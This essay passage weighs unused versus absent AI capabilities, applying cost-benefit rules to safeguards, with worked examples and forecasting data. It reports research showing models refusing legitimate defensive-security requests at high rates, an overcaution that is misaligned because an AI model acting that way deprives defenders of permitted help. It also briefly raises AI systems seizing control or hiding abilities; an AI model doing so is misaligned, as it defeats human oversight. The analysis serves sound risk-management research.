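Researchers disagree about how much more today's models could do if people used them better. Those who expect a lot more point out that users kept discovering abilities in earlier models long after their release. Companies now move to the next model before they have studied the last one thoroughly, so many abilities may remain undiscovered. If so, tests understate models' dangerous abilities as well as their useful ones.

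Sceptics reply that reward training already draws out most of the capabilities that are easy to reach. When a model misunderstands an unfamiliar program, more elaborate prompts often don't help, which suggests that it lacks the skill. A prompt that does work may contain much of its writer's own thinking, in which case the writer deserves some of the credit. Letting a model think for longer can improve its answers, but the extra computation soon becomes hard to justify.

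One test would be to apply every technique discovered in the past year to a model from a year ago. If it then matched today's models, much of the apparent progress would have come from better use of skills the older model already had.

A position between these two is that most of the untapped skill lies in messy work whose results are hard to check. Companies can reward a model for code that passes its tests, but rewarding good judgement about a patient or a business is much harder. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop and attributed many of the model's mistakes to a lack of suitable tools and careful instructions.

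On this view, performance on checkable tasks gives a rough upper limit on how well a model could do messier work. If a model does very well on programming problems of a certain difficulty, a cautious forecaster can assume that better elicitation would bring its messier work up to the same standard. The weak point is judging which messy tasks are as hard as those programming problems. The limit could also fail for more advanced models if current elicitation methods gradually stop working on them, which could happen even if the models aren't deliberately hiding their abilities.

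Messy work may also need skills that the tidy version doesn't. Cursor built its own test from its engineers' real requests. The typical request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public tests, and the typical solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. A model that does well on the public tests and badly on Cursor's might be failing to use its programming skill, or it might be poor at working out what a vague request means. Cursor trained its model on tasks resembling real sessions, which could help in either case, so the model's success doesn't show how much of the skill it had before.

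### Useful work as a separate problem from safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats drawing out useful capabilities as a separate task from making AI systems safe, though many of the same tools serve both. In his essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, he describes the main difficulty with safety as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely test whether a powerful system would seize control if it had a real opportunity, and if it did seize control, they might not get a second try.

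Developers usually get more tries at drawing out useful work. If a system can't or won't do anything catastrophic, they can see where it underperforms, change the instructions or the training, and test it again. The pharmacy could do this with simulated customers before its assistant spoke to a real one.

But the two tasks affect each other. An isolated system with one narrow job is fairly easy to keep safe. Getting the full benefit from a capable system means giving it more tools, freedom and influence over the world, so its developers have to ensure that it behaves safely in many more situations.

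Carlsmith also considers complete success at safety, where a system would follow instructions reliably even when it had dangerous options. Its developers could then tell it to try its hardest. That would work for the informed assistant, but the uninformed one still wouldn't know about carbamazepine, however hard it tried. Carlsmith recognises this limit, noting that AI systems haven't cured cancer largely because they lack the capabilities.

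Carlsmith observes that developers struggle to get consistently good behaviour from current models, even when the models are capable of it, people can recognise it, and failure would not be catastrophic. He attributes this partly to ordinary causes, such as too little of the right training data, rather than to models hiding what they can do.

Trial and error also depends on recognising errors. A pharmacist can tell whether an assistant has left out a warning, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has given its best answer to one of Carlsmith's other examples, such as how to find a just approach to poverty or design better political institutions. People disagree about what a good answer would be, so a developer who got a mediocre one might not know that the model could have done better.

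## How much precaution each case justifies

Developers often have to act before they know whether a capability is unused or absent, so they can wrongly treat an unused capability as absent or an absent one as unused.

| | Harmful capability | Useful capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unused, but treated as absent | The developer releases the model without safeguards, and somebody later uses it to attack the hospital | The pharmacy pays to teach its assistant something it already knew |
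| Absent, but treated as unused | The developer pays for safeguards against an attack the model can't write, and they block some legitimate work | The pharmacy tells its assistant to check for interactions, and it wrongly reassures customers |

Overlooking a harmful capability is usually worse than wrongly assuming the system has it, but the reverse is often true for useful capabilities.

### A rule for harmful capabilities

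Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard, such as a filter, for a model that may be able to write an attack. Let

- q be the probability that the model has the capability,
- r the chance per year that non-use breaks down, if the model has it,
- s the share of the resulting harm that the safeguard prevents,
- L the loss if the harm happens,
- K the yearly cost of the safeguard, including any legitimate work it blocks.

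The safeguard is worth having when

q × r × s × L > K

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 5%, s is 80% and L is $1 billion. If the model certainly has the capability, the safeguard prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $40 million a year, so the developer should pay at most that much for it.

| Probability that the capability is present (q) | Most the safeguard should cost per year |
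|---|---|
| 100% | $40 million |
| 20% | $8 million |
| 1% | $0.4 million |

A capability known to be present but unused justifies a hundred times as much spending on precautions as one with a 1% chance of being present. But that 1% chance still justifies a cheap safeguard. Acting whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a capability makes sense when the safeguard is cheap or the potential loss is large, but much less sense when the safeguard is expensive and the potential loss is modest.

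The rule also implies how much testing is worth. If the safeguard costs $2 million a year, it is worth having if q is above 5%, so a developer who initially puts q at 20% would install it. A perfect test would have an 80% chance of showing that the capability is absent, which would save the $2 million, so the test would be worth up to $1.6 million in the first year. Real tests are worth less, particularly when a model scores just below a threshold. The AI Security Institute warns against being confident in such cases that the model lacks the capability.

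### Risk thresholds and the estimates behind them

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

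When Koessler and colleagues wrote, AI companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. In terms of the rule, they were leaving out r, which can make a threshold too strict. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), no developer had explicitly set a tolerance for risk in terms of probability and severity. Developers set one implicitly when they chose their safeguards, and outsiders mostly couldn't tell what it was. Under the European code, developers must now estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the results with tiers defined in advance, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

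Yet Koessler and colleagues advise companies to keep relying mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set them, because risk estimates are so unreliable. Forecasts about biological weapons are one example.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required screening of synthetic DNA orders. Those measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, so s would be about 89%. If such an epidemic cost $1 trillion, the measures would be worth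 $8.5 billion a year.

The case is less clear than the median suggests, because forecasters disagree widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. At $1 trillion per outbreak, that range implies an expected loss of $50 million to $10 billion a year.

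The forecasters also predicted the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Their median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, but 5.2% did. After they saw this result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Experts can also underestimate AI. Most of those the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed didn't expect it to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

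Developers can estimate s more directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts with the risk from a model without safeguards, then has testers measure how much time a user needs to get past the safeguards. Combining these with an estimate of how much effort attackers would be willing to make gives the remaining risk, though that estimate is still largely a judgement.

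Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, and they consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous and very uncertain situations. One alternative they describe, which planners use for climate risks, is to look for a choice that does well across many plausible futures. The rule can be used in a similar way, by checking whether a safeguard is worth having across the plausible values of r. With q at 20%, s at 80% and L at $1 billion, a $2 million safeguard is worth having if r is above 1.25%. The developer doesn't have to decide whether r is 3% or 10%, because the safeguard is worth having in both cases.

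### Losses that don't fit into one number

Multiplying probability by loss treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths like one certain death. Many people would take more trouble to avoid the first, partly because a society can't recover from some disasters. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for harm that is severe and irreversible. They cite the Dutch nuclear industry, whose limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills 100 people, ten times as many, the limit is a hundred times stricter.

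How a loss is spread also matters. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. He observed that many people consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each.

The people who pay for a safeguard are often not the ones it protects. Suppose the developer would bear only $50 million of the $1 billion loss, and the hospital and its patients would bear the rest. At q = 20%, the developer's own interest would then justify spending only $400,000 a year, although the safeguard is worth $8 million to everyone together. A company in that position also has a reason to produce low estimates of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West want this decided by democratic deliberation, and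 quote Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with estimating the risk.

The rule also applies to each capability separately, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that the risk from a single capability may be too low to cause concern until the model can combine it with another. The rule counts an absent capability as harmless, which understates the risk from a downloadable model if an attacker can add the missing capability for $100.

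### What excessive refusal costs

A safeguard that blocks useful work does harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured part of this harm in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague and evasive answers as refusals.

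The models refused most often where help was most needed. They refused 43.8% of requests for *hardening*, which means closing off the weak points in a system, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, but only 13.7% of the same tasks when Campbell and colleagues removed that statement. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to have permission. Newer models may do better, but the problem will remain as long as defenders and attackers ask for the same things in the same words.

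Other measurements are harder to convert into an estimate of harm. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio input on harmless requests that seem harmful, and Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average. But the requests were chosen to cause this mistake, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message, by comparing cases in old chat logs where a model refused one request but answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A company would count those departures as a loss, but some of them benefit society, because the requests came from the riskier part of the logs and some of the users presumably wanted help with something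 harmful.

Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year to run and wrongly blocks 100,000 requests, each of which wastes $20 of somebody's time. The wasted time raises K from $1 million to $3 million. Blocked requests can also reduce s if they stop defenders from preventing attacks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. A filter that blocked that work would have slowed the investigation, making the next attack harder to prevent.

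### What the opposing intuitions assume

Some people think a developer shouldn't have to take precautions against a capability nobody has misused, while others think any dangerous capability must be removed. Either view can be right, depending on the values of r and L.

The table below shows how high r must be for each of two measures to be worth its cost, if the model certainly has the capability. The first is a filter that costs $2 million a year and prevents 80% of the harm. The second is complete removal, which prevents all of the harm but costs $200 million a year in lost useful work. These figures are invented too.

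| Loss (L) | Filter | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5% a year | Never |
| $1 billion | 0.25% a year | 20% a year |
| $1 trillion | 0.00025% a year | 0.02% a year |

Someone who rejects even the filter has to believe that the loss would be small or that the capability will almost never be used. For a $1 billion loss, r would have to be below 0.25%, or less than once in 400 years. A clean record is very weak evidence that r is so low. Even if r were 5%, there would be a 60% chance of ten years without an incident. Showing with 95% confidence that r is below 0.25% would take about 1,200 clean years, or one clean year in each of 1,200 similar and independent deployments. No current model has a record like that against determined attackers. The intuition is sound for small losses. It is also right that a developer deserves no punishment for harm that hasn't occurred, but that is no objection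 to precautions, because they aren't punishments.

People who demand removal assume an enormous L, and often a small K as well. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) openly makes both assumptions. It describes the loss from a failure in pandemic biology as arguably "too high to take chances", and predicts that leaving the dangerous publications out of the training data would harm no uses except research in the affected fields. In the table, removal is worth its cost for a $1 trillion loss even if the harm would happen only once in 5,000 years, while the attack on the hospital would have to happen at least once every five years to justify removal.

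Removal also has to be worth its extra cost over the filter. At r = 5% and L = $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and the filter already prevents $40 million of it. Removal can prevent at most the remaining $10 million, so it isn't worth an extra $198 million.

Calling some losses infinite doesn't help, because any probability above zero would then justify any expense. No test brings q down to exactly zero, so the developer would have to treat every model as dangerous, including those that can't do the harmful thing.

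### When to draw out before training

For a useful capability, the pharmacy has to choose between trying to draw it out and paying for training. Suppose that writing new instructions and trying them on simulated customers costs $2,000 and takes a week, while training costs $200,000 and takes eight weeks. Let p be the chance that the instructions work, which requires both that the assistant has the information and that the instructions get it to apply it. Trying them first saves money, on average, when

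p × $200,000 > $2,000

or whenever p is above 1%. A cheap attempt should therefore usually come first, even if it will probably fail.

Urgency complicates this, so the next table gives both the average cost and the average time until the assistant works, assuming the training is certain to succeed.

| Chance that instructions work | Instructions first | Training at once | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
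| 50% | $102,000, 5 weeks | $200,000, 8 weeks | $202,000, 4.5 weeks |
| 10% | $182,000, 8.2 weeks | $200,000, 8 weeks | $202,000, 7.3 weeks |

At 50%, trying the instructions first is cheaper and faster than going straight to training, so being in a hurry is no reason to skip them. At 10%, it is slightly slower on average. If the same staff had to do both jobs and each week of delay cost more than $90,000, the pharmacy should start with the training. If it has enough staff to do both at once, a serious emergency justifies doing so. The pharmacy should also supply the missing knowledge first when that is quicker than experimenting with instructions, as it would be if it could connect an interaction database in an afternoon.

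Often the pharmacy can remove the urgency by having a pharmacist read the answers while it tries the cheap remedy.

It shouldn't judge that remedy by accuracy alone. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives a model a point for each correct answer or justified refusal, and subtracts more for wrong answers that could do more harm. Needless refusals use up a limited budget for follow-up work. An assistant that sometimes sends a customer to the pharmacist unnecessarily can therefore score higher than one that answers every question but wrongly tells one woman in a hundred that her contraceptive will work.
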